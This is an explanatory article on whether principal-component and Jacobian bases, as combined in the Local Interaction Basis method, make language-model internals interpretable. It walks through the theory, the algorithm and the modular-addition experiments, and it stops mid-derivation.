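# Do principal-component and Jacobian bases reveal interpretable features in language models?

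## What is a feature, and what does choosing a basis mean?

Principal-component and Jacobian bases are alternative sets of coordinate axes for describing the internal activity of a neural network. Principal components are the directions along which the activity varies most. Jacobians measure how strongly a small change in one layer affects a later one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a trained network's internals to work out what it computes, hope that well-chosen axes will each stand for something a person can understand. In 2024 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research combined the two ideas in a method it named the Local Interaction Basis (LIB). *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the method on two kinds of small network and on two language models. It had some success on the small networks, but it did not make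 the language models any easier to interpret.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for one input is its activation. In a language model, each layer produces one activation for every token (a word or piece of a word). An activation with $d$ entries is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, called the activation space, and each entry is a coordinate of that point. In many layers, each coordinate is the output of a single neuron.

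Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector, passes the vector through a series of blocks, and converts the result into a score for every possible next token. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. This sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the channel through which all layers pass information to one another. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. GPT2-small, the larger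 of the two language models in the LIB experiments, has 768.

### Why single neurons are often the wrong unit

Certain neurons in image classifiers respond to curves and little else. Neurons that respond to one recognisable thing seem to be rare in large language models, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in vision models that fire on both "poetry" and "dice". It also cites a large-scale attempt to label GPT-2's neurons automatically, in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons. The explanation captured more than half of a neuron's variance in only 5,203 cases, under 2 per cent.

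The case against individual coordinates is stronger for the residual stream, because nothing in the architecture makes one set of axes special. If we rotate the residual stream and apply the reverse rotation inside every weight matrix that touches it, every coordinate changes but the model behaves exactly as before. However, in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined evidence that the coordinates of trained models are not fully arbitrary. They tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

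Unlike the residual stream, MLP layers have a natural basis, their neurons, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, the most popular alternative (discussed below). They also found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test. Dismissing neurons altogether would therefore be too strong, but the result doesn't provide axes for the residual stream.

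### Features as directions

Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses, in which a feature is a neuron, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary or a component of a circuit. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". The second, a concept that humans understand, is too narrow because a protein-folding network may rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet described. They leaned towards the third, a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

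For LIB, a feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network uses as well as represents. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) shows why representation alone is not enough. A plane in some middle layer can perfectly separate two groups of inputs, and the final output may still not distinguish them.

The usual working assumption is that features correspond to directions in activation space. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and is present with strength $f_i$, the activation is

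$$x = \sum_i f_i\, w_i .$$

In the standard example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender had a direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has known counterexamples. For instance, language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. Whether a linear method works also depends on which feature is tested. In a network trained on the board game Othello, simple linear classifiers could tell black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but they could tell whether a stone belonged to the player about to move with 99 per cent accuracy. LIB and most competing methods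 assume the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

### Bases and overcomplete sets

Suppose that features are directions. It remains to find out which directions, and how many.

A basis is a set of axes $b_i$ that lets every activation be written in exactly one way as $x = \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i b_i$, where the $c_i$ are its coordinates. For example, the activation $(3, 1)$ has coordinates 2 and 1 along the axes $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, because $2\cdot(1,1) + 1\cdot(1,-1) = (3,1)$. Changing the basis changes these coordinates but not the activation or the network. If the network's real features lie along those diagonal axes, each of the original neurons mixes both features and looks polysemantic, and changing to the diagonal basis is enough to separate them.

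A basis of a $d$-dimensional space has $d$ vectors, so at most $d$ features can each have their own axis. A network may store more than $d$ features through superposition, which represents them along directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others appear to be slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

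Five directions in a plane form an overcomplete set, one with more directions than the space has dimensions. An activation then has many possible descriptions. With $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ all available, the point $(1,1)$ is the sum of two of them and also equals the third by itself, so something has to break the tie. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks it in favour of few terms. It is a small network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation $x$ as a weighted sum $\hat{x}$ of them, with weights $c$. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimise

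$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1 ,$$

where the left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises large or numerous weights, and $\alpha$ sets the exchange rate between them.

Bushnaq and colleagues start from this fork. Since neurons do not match features one to one, they see two possibilities:

- Option (a): the network has more features than dimensions, each of them active only occasionally, and holds them in superposition.
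- Option (b): the network has no more features than dimensions, but their directions do not line up with the neurons.

Polysemantic neurons are consistent with both options, since either superposition or a badly chosen basis would produce them. Mixed cases are also possible, with some regions of the activation space crowded with rarely active features and others holding a few features that are always active. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged the existing interpretability results under option (a), but counted its greater complexity against it and set out to test option (b). LIB assumes that a basis is enough. If so, there is an exact set of axes to find, each activation has a unique description, and there is no trade-off to tune. But no basis can give every feature its own axis if there are more features than dimensions.

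### Two ways of ranking directions

Even under option (b), a space has infinitely many bases, and some rule must pick one out.

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses axes by variance. The first axis is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later axis is the direction of greatest remaining variance that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive the axes as solutions of $S a = \lambda a$, where $S$ is the matrix of variances and covariances, $a$ is an axis and $\lambda$ is the variance along it. They also apply PCA to nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The top component carried 78.8 per cent of the variance and amounted to overall size, and the next carried 16.7 per cent and captured an aspect of shape, although neither property was specified in advance. People who run PCA on a language model's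 activations hope that the components will also turn out to be interpretable.

A Jacobian basis consists of directions chosen by their effect on a later layer. If a layer with activation $x$ feeds a later layer with activation $y$, the Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial y_i / \partial x_j$, which measure how much output $i$ changes when input $j$ changes slightly. For a linear layer, the Jacobian is the weight matrix. For a nonlinear layer, it varies with the input, so a method that needs a single basis has to combine Jacobians from many inputs.

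The singular value decomposition (SVD), $J = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, gives axes for such a table. The columns of $V$, called the right singular vectors, are perpendicular input directions. The matrix maps each one to an output direction, a column of $U$, and scales it by the corresponding singular value in $\Sigma$. If a singular value is zero, a small change in the input along that direction has no effect on the output.

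The two rules can disagree completely. Let an activation have two uncorrelated coordinates, $x_1$ with variance 9 and $x_2$ with variance 1, and let the next layer compute $y = 2x_2$. PCA ranks $x_1$ first because it has 90 per cent of the variance. The Jacobian is $(0, 2)$, so $x_1$ has singular value 0 and $x_2$ has singular value 2. Deleting $x_1$ would remove 90 per cent of the variance without changing $y$, whereas keeping only $x_1$ would lose all the information needed to compute $y$.

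Real networks show a milder version of this. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute (a linear function) and one hard (a highly nonlinear one). The network learned both perfectly, and its final layer used them in the same way. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. The leading principal components clearly separated the inputs by the easy property but barely separated them by the hard one.

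A raw Jacobian measures effect per unit of change, but not how much each coordinate actually changes. If the next layer instead computed $y = x_1 + 2x_2$, the Jacobian would give $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$, even though $x_1$ would contribute 9 of the 13 units of variance in $y$. Rescaling both coordinates to variance 1 changes the weights to 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. LIB therefore rescales the activations with PCA before using the Jacobians.

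### What would make a basis good

People mean different things when they call a basis good, and a basis can be good in one sense and useless in another.

Calling a basis interpretable may mean that a person can name its directions. To test this, someone looks at the inputs with high values along a direction, describes what they have in common, and checks whether the description predicts the values on new inputs. Cunningham and colleagues automated this test. A language model writes the description and uses it to predict the direction's activation on other text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

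They may instead mean that its directions are computationally relevant, so that changing the activation along one of them changes what later layers compute. A direction can have an obvious name without being relevant in this sense. In the example above, $x_1$ might track sentence length exactly even though the network doesn't use sentence length.

Or they may mean that its directions interact sparsely. In a graph of these interactions, each direction in two adjacent layers is a node, and an edge connects two nodes if one influences the other. The interactions are sparse if the network still performs well after most edges are removed, weakest first. Sparsity depends on the choice of axes even when relevance does not. If a layer computes $y_1 = 3x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$, the graph has two edges. Rotating the input axes by 45 degrees while keeping the output axes fixed gives a graph with four edges,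 though every input direction in both graphs affects the output.

Relevance and sparse interaction are mathematical properties that a procedure can target directly, but they don't guarantee that the resulting axes have a meaning a person could name. Any matrix has an SVD, even one filled with random numbers, and the interactions along its singular vectors are one to one, but those vectors need not mean anything. Bushnaq and colleagues expected that in a trained network, axes chosen for relevance and sparse interaction would turn out to be meaningful features.

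The question is whether people can interpret a language model's axes when they are chosen using variance, Jacobians or both. An axis may matter to the computation or simplify its graph without being interpretable. If a model has no more features than dimensions, some linear change of axes should expose them, and variance and downstream effect are sensible guides for finding it. If it has more features than dimensions, some features will share axes in every basis, and Jacobians could help only in some way other than supplying a basis.

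## How is a basis built from principal components and Jacobians?

LIB keeps the directions that vary across the data and also affect the next layer. This choice is justified by a theory of redundant weights. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out that many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. If some weights can change without affecting behaviour, part of what we see inside the network has nothing to do with the computation and may hide the parts that do. They propose describing the network in a way that leaves out this redundancy.

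### Free directions in the loss

If a network computes $y = abx$ from two weights, $a$ and $b$, then doubling $a$ and halving $b$ doesn't change the output, because only their product matters. Attention layers have the same redundancy on a larger scale, since each head's weight matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect the output only through their product $W_O W_V$.

The loss is the error that training reduces, and we can picture it as a landscape with one dimension for each weight. Redundancy then appears as a free direction, along which the weights can move while the loss stays at its minimum. Singular learning theory, a statistical theory due to Sumio Watanabe, predicts that training is biased towards solutions with many free directions and that such solutions generalise better to new data. The theory measures freedom by the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of weight settings whose loss lies within $\epsilon$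 of the minimum. The learning coefficient describes how fast this volume grows:

$$\lambda(\epsilon) = \epsilon\, \frac{d}{d\epsilon} \log V(\epsilon).$$

Suppose that $k$ weights each add a squared term to the loss and the others add nothing. The volume is then proportional to $\epsilon^{k/2}$, so the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is $k/2$. In this case $2\lambda$ equals the number of weights that affect the loss, and Bushnaq and colleagues call $2\lambda$ the effective parameter count.

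The standard theory needed two changes to be useful for interpretability. The first replaces the training loss with a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's, because two networks can make the same number of mistakes and still behave differently. The second keeps $\epsilon$ finite instead of letting it shrink to zero, because a trained network is an algorithm plus some noise that doesn't need explaining. How large $\epsilon$ should be is an open problem.

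### Where the free directions come from

Let a layer with activation $f$ pass $p = Wf$ to the next layer's nonlinearity, and let $y$ be the network's final output. By the chain rule, the effect of one weight on one output is

$$\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial p_i}\, f_j ,$$

which is an entry of a Jacobian times an entry of the activation. A linear dependence in either factor can leave free directions in the loss.

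Linearly dependent activations are the simpler case. If $f_2 = 3f_1$ on every input, then raising $W_{i1}$ by 3 and lowering $W_{i2}$ by 1 leaves $p_i$ unchanged. The same is true for every neuron $i$ in the next layer, so a single dependence among the activations gives one free direction in weight space for each of those neurons.

Dependent Jacobians work in a similar way on the other side of the weight matrix. If the output depends on $p_1$ and $p_2$ only through their sum, we can add an amount to the weights feeding $p_1$ and subtract the same amount from the weights feeding $p_2$ without changing the output. However, a Jacobian describes only small changes. If the output is $y = p^2$ and $p$ is zero on all the data, the derivative is zero at every data point, yet a larger change in $p$ does alter the output. So a dependence among Jacobians guarantees that the loss has no curvature along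 certain directions, but larger weight changes along those directions can still alter the output.

Redundancy can also come from the nonlinearities. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. If two ReLU neurons are synchronised, meaning they fire on exactly the same inputs, the pair acts like a linear map, so we can blend their incoming weights and undo the blend in their outgoing weights. LIB does not use this kind of redundancy.

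Exact dependences rarely occur in trained networks, but some directions have very little variance or effect. Because the theory uses a finite $\epsilon$, these directions count as approximately free.

Bushnaq and colleagues prove part of the link from redundancy to sparse interactions. For a fully connected ReLU network, they construct a representation that has at least one non-interacting pair of directions for every effective parameter lost to dependent activations or synchronised neurons. They describe this construction as too cumbersome for practical use. LIB is a different representation. It ignores synchronised neurons and uses dependent Jacobians, which the proof leaves out. For LIB itself, their proof covers only networks without nonlinearities. They conjecture that the resulting axes will be easier to interpret, and their argument that training favours modular networks is heuristic.

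### From the loss to two matrices

To remove the redundancy, we need to know in which directions the loss is flat. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, has this information. For the weights of one layer, up to a constant factor, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x f_j f_{j'} \sum_k \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial p_i}\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial p_{i'}} ,$$

where the outer sum runs over $n$ inputs. This matrix is enormous. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 590,000 weights, so its Hessian has about 350 billion entries.

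To make the problem manageable, we assume that the activation and Jacobian parts can be averaged separately, as if they were independent, and that layers don't interact much, so each has its own Hessian. Each layer's Hessian then factors into two matrices with about 590,000 entries each, one built from activations and one from Jacobians. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced this kind of approximation, known as K-FAC, to speed up training. Bushnaq and colleagues call the assumptions strong and suggest that dropping them might require an overcomplete set of directions.

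Later evidence suggests that the factorisation captures real structure in a language model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) applied it to the weights of OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. They split MLP weight matrices into components, each pairing an activation direction with a gradient direction, and removed the components with the least curvature from three layers. The edited model recited 3.4 per cent of a set of memorised training passages word for word, down from 99.9 per cent. It kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original scores on logical reasoning, but only 66 to 74 per cent on arithmetic. Removing small singular values from the weight matrices, which requires no data, reduced recitation about as much, to 3.0 per cent. The experiment tested large groups of components, so it provides little evidence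 about whether a single axis has a meaning.

LIB needs axes for the activations and not for the weights. Carrying the Jacobians one step further back, through $W$, gives two matrices of the same size:

$$G_{jj'} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x f_j f_{j'} , \qquad M_{jj'} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \sum_k \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial f_j}\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial f_{j'}} .$$

$G$ measures how the activations vary, and $M$ measures how strongly the output responds to them. $M$ is closely related to the average gradient outer product, which *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) connects to the features that networks learn. We want a basis in which both matrices are diagonal. A rotation alone usually can't achieve this, because two symmetric matrices rarely have the same eigenvectors. We therefore whiten the activations first, rescaling the principal components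 to variance 1, which turns $G$ into the identity matrix. Rotations leave the identity unchanged, so we can then rotate to the eigenvectors of $M$, computed in the whitened coordinates.

Engineers use the same pair of matrices to simplify simulations. *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* (Otto, Padovan and Rowley, 2022) studies fluid flows in which low-variance disturbances strongly influence what happens later. A model that keeps only the leading principal components discards these disturbances and forecasts badly. The paper's method instead keeps the directions with the largest combined variance and sensitivity. If the data are Gaussian, the best prediction from the kept directions has a mean squared error no greater than the sum of the discarded eigenvalues of $M$, computed in whitened coordinates. This bound is a good reason to drop directions with small eigenvalues,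 but it doesn't favor any particular set of axes for the remaining directions, because rotating those axes among themselves leaves the error unchanged.

The resulting basis has another advantage over plain PCA. Bushnaq and colleagues show that any invertible linear change of a layer's coordinates leaves it the same, except for the signs of its axes, unless $M$ has equal eigenvalues. With plain PCA, doubling one coordinate and halving the weights that read from it can turn the principal components towards that coordinate, even though the network behaves as before.

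### The algorithm

The version described so far takes Jacobians from a layer to the final output, but LIB takes them to the next layer to simplify the interactions between neighbouring layers. Bushnaq and colleagues first append a constant 1 to every activation, which lets them treat bias terms as ordinary weights and write mean subtraction as a matrix multiplication. They then process each layer $l$ as follows.

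1. Subtract the mean of each coordinate over the dataset. The matrix $H$ does this.
2. Compute $G$ from the centred activations and decompose it as $G = U^\top D U$. The rows of $U$ are the principal axes, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the variances along them. Multiply by $U$ to rotate to these axes.
3. Multiply by $(D^{1/2})^+$, where the plus sign stands for the pseudo-inverse. This divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, but sets it to zero if its variance is practically zero. Call the result $\tilde f$.
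4. For every input, compute the Jacobian $J_{ij} = \partial \hat f^{\,l+1}_i / \partial \tilde f^{\,l}_j$, where $\hat f^{\,l+1}$ holds the finished LIB features of the next layer. Pool the Jacobians into $M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x J^\top J$.
5. Decompose $M$ as $V^\top \Lambda V$ and multiply by $V$, whose rows are the eigenvectors. These are the right singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked into one tall matrix.
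6. Drop directions with eigenvalues near zero and multiply the others by the square roots of their eigenvalues.

The whole transformation is a single matrix,

$$\hat f = C f, \qquad C = \Lambda^{1/2}\, V\, (D^{1/2})^{+}\, U\, H .$$

The factors act from right to left. The rescaling has to come after the rotation, since each eigenvalue belongs to one of the rotated axes. The LIB paper also prints a version with $V$ and $\Lambda^{1/2}$ swapped, which reverses this order.

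Whitening scales up directions that hardly vary until they vary as much as all the others. The rescaling at the end corrects for this. A Jacobian with respect to whitened coordinates measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation change, so a direction that hardly varied before whitening gets a small eigenvalue unless the next layer is unusually sensitive to it.

The calculation has to run backwards from the final layer, since step 4 needs the finished features of the next layer. The final layer uses $C = UH$, which is PCA without whitening, so output directions with more variance get more weight. Every earlier layer inherits this weighting, even though each Jacobian spans a single step. A feature that matters little to the output is small in its own layer's basis, so directions that affect only that feature get small eigenvalues one layer earlier.

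### A worked example

Let a layer with two whitened coordinates feed the final layer through the Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both inputs affect both outputs, so the graph has four interactions. Since this layer is linear, $J$ is the same for every input, and

$$M = J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 4.25 & 3.75 \\ 3.75 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 8 and 0.5, with eigenvectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Moving the input one unit along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ changes the outputs by $(2.83, 0)$, and one unit along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ changes them by $(0, 0.71)$. Each new axis affects a single output, so only two interactions are left. The output axes needed no rotation because the two outputs are uncorrelated, so they are already principal components. Dropping the weaker axis would give a mean squared error of 0.5, equal to that axis's eigenvalue.

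Step 6 multiplies the new coordinates by $\sqrt8$ and $\sqrt{0.5}$. The layer then copies each feature to the output, and the size of the feature shows its importance. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that LIB makes all the connections one to one at every layer of a deep linear network. They also show that the features of each layer are the principal components of the network's output, traced back to that layer.

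Equal eigenvalues are a problem even in the linear case. If $J$ were twice the identity matrix, $M$ would be four times the identity, and any two perpendicular axes would be eigenvectors of $M$. The original axes would give two interactions and most others would give four, but $M$ would not distinguish between them.

With nonlinear layers, the singular vectors of the stacked Jacobians from many inputs are a reasonable guess at the best single basis. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the singular vectors give the sparsest interactions for any single input, but that they have not proved this for the stacked Jacobians.

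The guess can fail. Suppose that on half the inputs only the first output responds, with derivatives $(1, 0)$, and on the other half only the second output responds, with derivatives $(0.6, 0.8)$. The original axes give three interactions, because the first coordinate affects both outputs and the second coordinate affects one. The pooled matrix $M$ has eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2, with eigenvectors $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ and $(1,-2)/\sqrt5$. Each of these axes affects both outputs, so if we keep the output axes fixed, the rotation raises the number of interactions from three to four. Using $x_1$ and $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ as coordinates would reduce it to two, but they are correlated, and LIB allows only uncorrelated coordinates.

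### Adapting the method to transformers

LIB assumes that each layer is a function of the one before. In a transformer, the residual stream runs alongside the attention and MLP layers, so Bushnaq and colleagues join the parallel parts into one vector at each stage, which doesn't change what the model computes.

In a language model, PCA can treat each token position as another data point. The Jacobians are harder, because attention lets the activation at one position affect the next layer at many later positions. The matrix $M$ therefore pools over every pair of an input position $t$ and an output position $s$:

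$$M_{jj'} = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_x \sum_{s,t=1}^{T}\sum_i \frac{\partial \hat f_{i,s}}{\partial \tilde f_{j,t}}\, \frac{\partial \hat f_{i,s}}{\partial \tilde f_{j',t}} ,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in a sequence, $\hat f$ belongs to the next layer and $\tilde f$ to the current one. The result is one basis per layer, shared by all positions.

Computing these derivatives separately for each output position would be very slow, so we use a random projection. For each input, we draw a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, for every output position, multiply the next layer's features by these signs, add them up over positions, and differentiate the sum once. Squaring the result produces the terms we want, in which a sign is multiplied by itself to give 1, and unwanted terms that combine two different positions. The unwanted terms are positive as often as negative, so they tend to cancel over many inputs.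 The amount of computation now grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. Otto and colleagues use the same trick to avoid computing full gradients of a simulation with many outputs.

One draw of signs per input was enough. For MLP layers it gives the exact answer, since these layers don't mix positions. For attention layers, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the error was small compared with the error from a limited dataset, and that extra computing time was always better used on new inputs than on more draws. They tried projecting over the features $i$ as well as the positions, but the error was large even with as many draws as features, so they kept the full sum over features.

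Layer norm divides an activation by its standard deviation. Every input coordinate affects the standard deviation, which affects every output coordinate, so the graph of this simple rescaling would connect every input to every output. The LIB method therefore splits layer norm into two steps, each with a simple graph. The first computes the variance and stores it as an extra feature, which the LIB transformation leaves unchanged. The second divides the other features by the square root of the variance.

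### Measuring the interactions

To draw the interaction graph, we need a number for how strongly feature $j$ in one layer influences feature $i$ in the next. LIB uses integrated gradients, a method for dividing up credit for an output among its inputs. If $F$ is the function from one layer's features to the next layer's, the credit for one input $x$ is

$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z = \alpha f(x)} d\alpha .$$

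Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual activation, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's value. For example, if $F = z_1 z_2$ and the activation is $(3, 2)$, the output is 6. Multiplying each feature by its gradient at the endpoint would give each a credit of 6, for a total of 12, which is twice the output. Integrated gradients gives each a credit of 3, so the credits add up to the change in the output, a property called completeness.

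For a ReLU layer with its biases folded in, the gradient is constant along the line, so evaluating it once at the endpoint gives the exact integral. Bushnaq and colleagues used the same shortcut for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU and used in GPT-2, but for GELU the result is only approximate.

They chose integrated gradients because, on their account, no other method has completeness together with several other desirable properties, including consistent behaviour when the coordinates change. Such claims have a weaker mathematical basis than they seem to. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) examined a uniqueness theorem that machine-learning researchers had borrowed from economics. The original theorem was about sharing costs, and it assumed that costs never fall when demand rises. A neural network's outputs can fall, and without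 that assumption the borrowed claim is false. It becomes true with an added axiom that no input gets negative credit when the output can only rise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that all the known characterisations of integrated gradients fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Integrated gradients is still a reasonable way to measure interaction strength, but it is one of several.

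The weight of an edge is the root mean square of the credits over the dataset,

$$E_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_x A_{ij}(x)^2}\, .$$

A plain average would let positive and negative credits cancel, which could make a strong interaction look weak. For transformers, the credits from all input positions are summed before squaring, and the average also runs over output positions. In the two-by-two example, the four original edges have weights 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and the two LIB edges have weights 2.83 and 0.71. The rescaling in step 6 does not change these weights, because enlarging a feature shrinks the gradient with respect to it by the same factor.

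### Removing edges

The edge-ablation test measures how many edges the network needs to keep working. Counting edges with non-zero weight would be uninformative in a real network, because almost every pair of features interacts a little.

To remove the edge from feature $j$ to feature $i$, we run the layer once with feature $j$ set to zero and once normally. We take the value of feature $i$ from the first run and the values of all other features from the second, then pass the combined activation through the rest of the network. Removing many edges at once takes a separate run of the layer for each output feature with a different set of removed inputs.

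The test removes as many of a layer's edges as possible, starting with those of lowest weight, while keeping the network's accuracy or loss within a chosen limit. A bisection search finds the cut-off in 10 to 20 rounds. It first removes half the edges, then more or fewer depending on whether the network stays within the limit. The score is the number of edges left, so a lower score means sparser interactions.

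Running the same test on PCA axes provides a baseline for measuring what the Jacobian step adds. The score has two weaknesses. If the edge weights are a poor guide to importance, the test removes an essential edge early and stops too soon, which makes the basis look denser than it is. Setting features to zero can also produce activations that never occur in normal use, and the network's response to them may be misleading. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that the second affects most experiments of this type.

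They also used the test to compare LIB with its global variant, which computes $M$ from Jacobians to the final layer, as the original theory proposed. On a small transformer trained on modular addition, the global variant needed 131 edges across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP layer, while LIB needed 133 and 82. The features were very similar, and neither graph was clearly easier to interpret. Results were similar on TinyStories-1M, the smaller of the two language models, so they chose LIB because it takes less compute. This suggests that using Jacobians only to the next layer loses little, at least in networks of this size.

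### Looking for modules

The last step searches the graph for modules, which are groups of features that interact mainly with each other. If a network contains separate circuits for separate jobs, those circuits should show up as modules.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that training should favour modular structure because modules preserve free directions. In a network with the loss $w_1^2 w_2^2$, when both weights are zero, we can change either one alone without raising the loss, but changing both raises it. The two free directions interfere, so they give one degree of freedom instead of two. Free directions in modules that don't interact can't interfere in this way, so the modules' degrees of freedom add up. A more modular network should therefore have a lower effective parameter count, other things being equal. However, Bushnaq and colleagues hold the connections between modules fixed and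 don't work out what happens when these vary. Most good solutions to a real task may also not be modular.

The same reasoning suggests how to weigh edges when dividing up the graph. Connections that run through different features should add up roughly as logarithms, so LIB replaces each edge weight by

$$w_{ij} = \log (E_{ij}/\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the weight of the weakest edge that the network needs to stay accurate. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, two edges of weight 0.1 count for as much as one edge of weight 1.

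An algorithm then assigns every feature to a module so as to maximise the modularity score

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(w_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j),$$

where the sum runs over pairs of features in adjacent layers, $k_i$ is the total weight of the edges between feature $i$ and the other layer of the pair, and $m$ is the total weight of all edges. The factor $\delta(c_i, c_j)$ is 1 if the two features belong to the same module and 0 otherwise. The score is high when modules contain more edge weight than we would expect from how well connected their members are.

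Bushnaq and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm for this. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, designed it to replace the popular Louvain algorithm, which in their tests left up to 25 per cent of communities badly connected and up to 16 per cent disconnected. Leiden runs faster and guarantees that every community is connected. But $Q$ is only a proxy for the quantity used in the theory, the minimum number of features one would have to delete to separate two modules. Computing that number for a whole network is too computationally demanding, and Bushnaq and colleagues regard their search for modules as a first proof of concept.

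## What did the method find in small networks?

Before turning to language models, Bushnaq and colleagues tried LIB on two kinds of small network, using PCA as the baseline for both. One kind adds numbers. Researchers already knew roughly how such networks do this, so the team could check the features against that explanation. The other kind classifies small photographs.

### Addition on a circle

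The networks had to do modular addition, computing $x + y$ mod 113. Sums wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so $100 + 50$ gives 37. Each network was a one-block transformer with a residual stream of width 128, four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons in the MLP and no layer norm. The input was $x$, $y$ and an equals sign, and the network output its answer at the equals sign.

There are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible sums. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them, computed both bases from the same 30 per cent, and kept the rest for testing. They trained five copies from different random seeds, and all five reached 100 per cent accuracy on the test sums.

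Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had already worked out how a transformer with this architecture solves the task. It places every number on a circle. The number $x$ gets the angle $\omega_k x$, with $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$, where the frequency $k$ is the number of full turns made as $x$ goes from 0 to 113. The embedding, the first layer, stores the cosine and sine of this angle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the values for $x$ and $y$ using two school identities:

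$$\cos \omega_k(x+y) = \cos\omega_k x\,\cos\omega_k y - \sin\omega_k x\,\sin\omega_k y ,$$

$$\sin \omega_k(x+y) = \sin\omega_k x\,\cos\omega_k y + \cos\omega_k x\,\sin\omega_k y .$$

Wrapping around takes no extra work, because adding 113 to a number adds exactly $k$ full turns to its angle. To score a candidate answer $c$, the output weights compute

$$\cos \omega_k(x+y-c) = \cos\omega_k(x+y)\,\cos\omega_k c + \sin\omega_k(x+y)\,\sin\omega_k c ,$$

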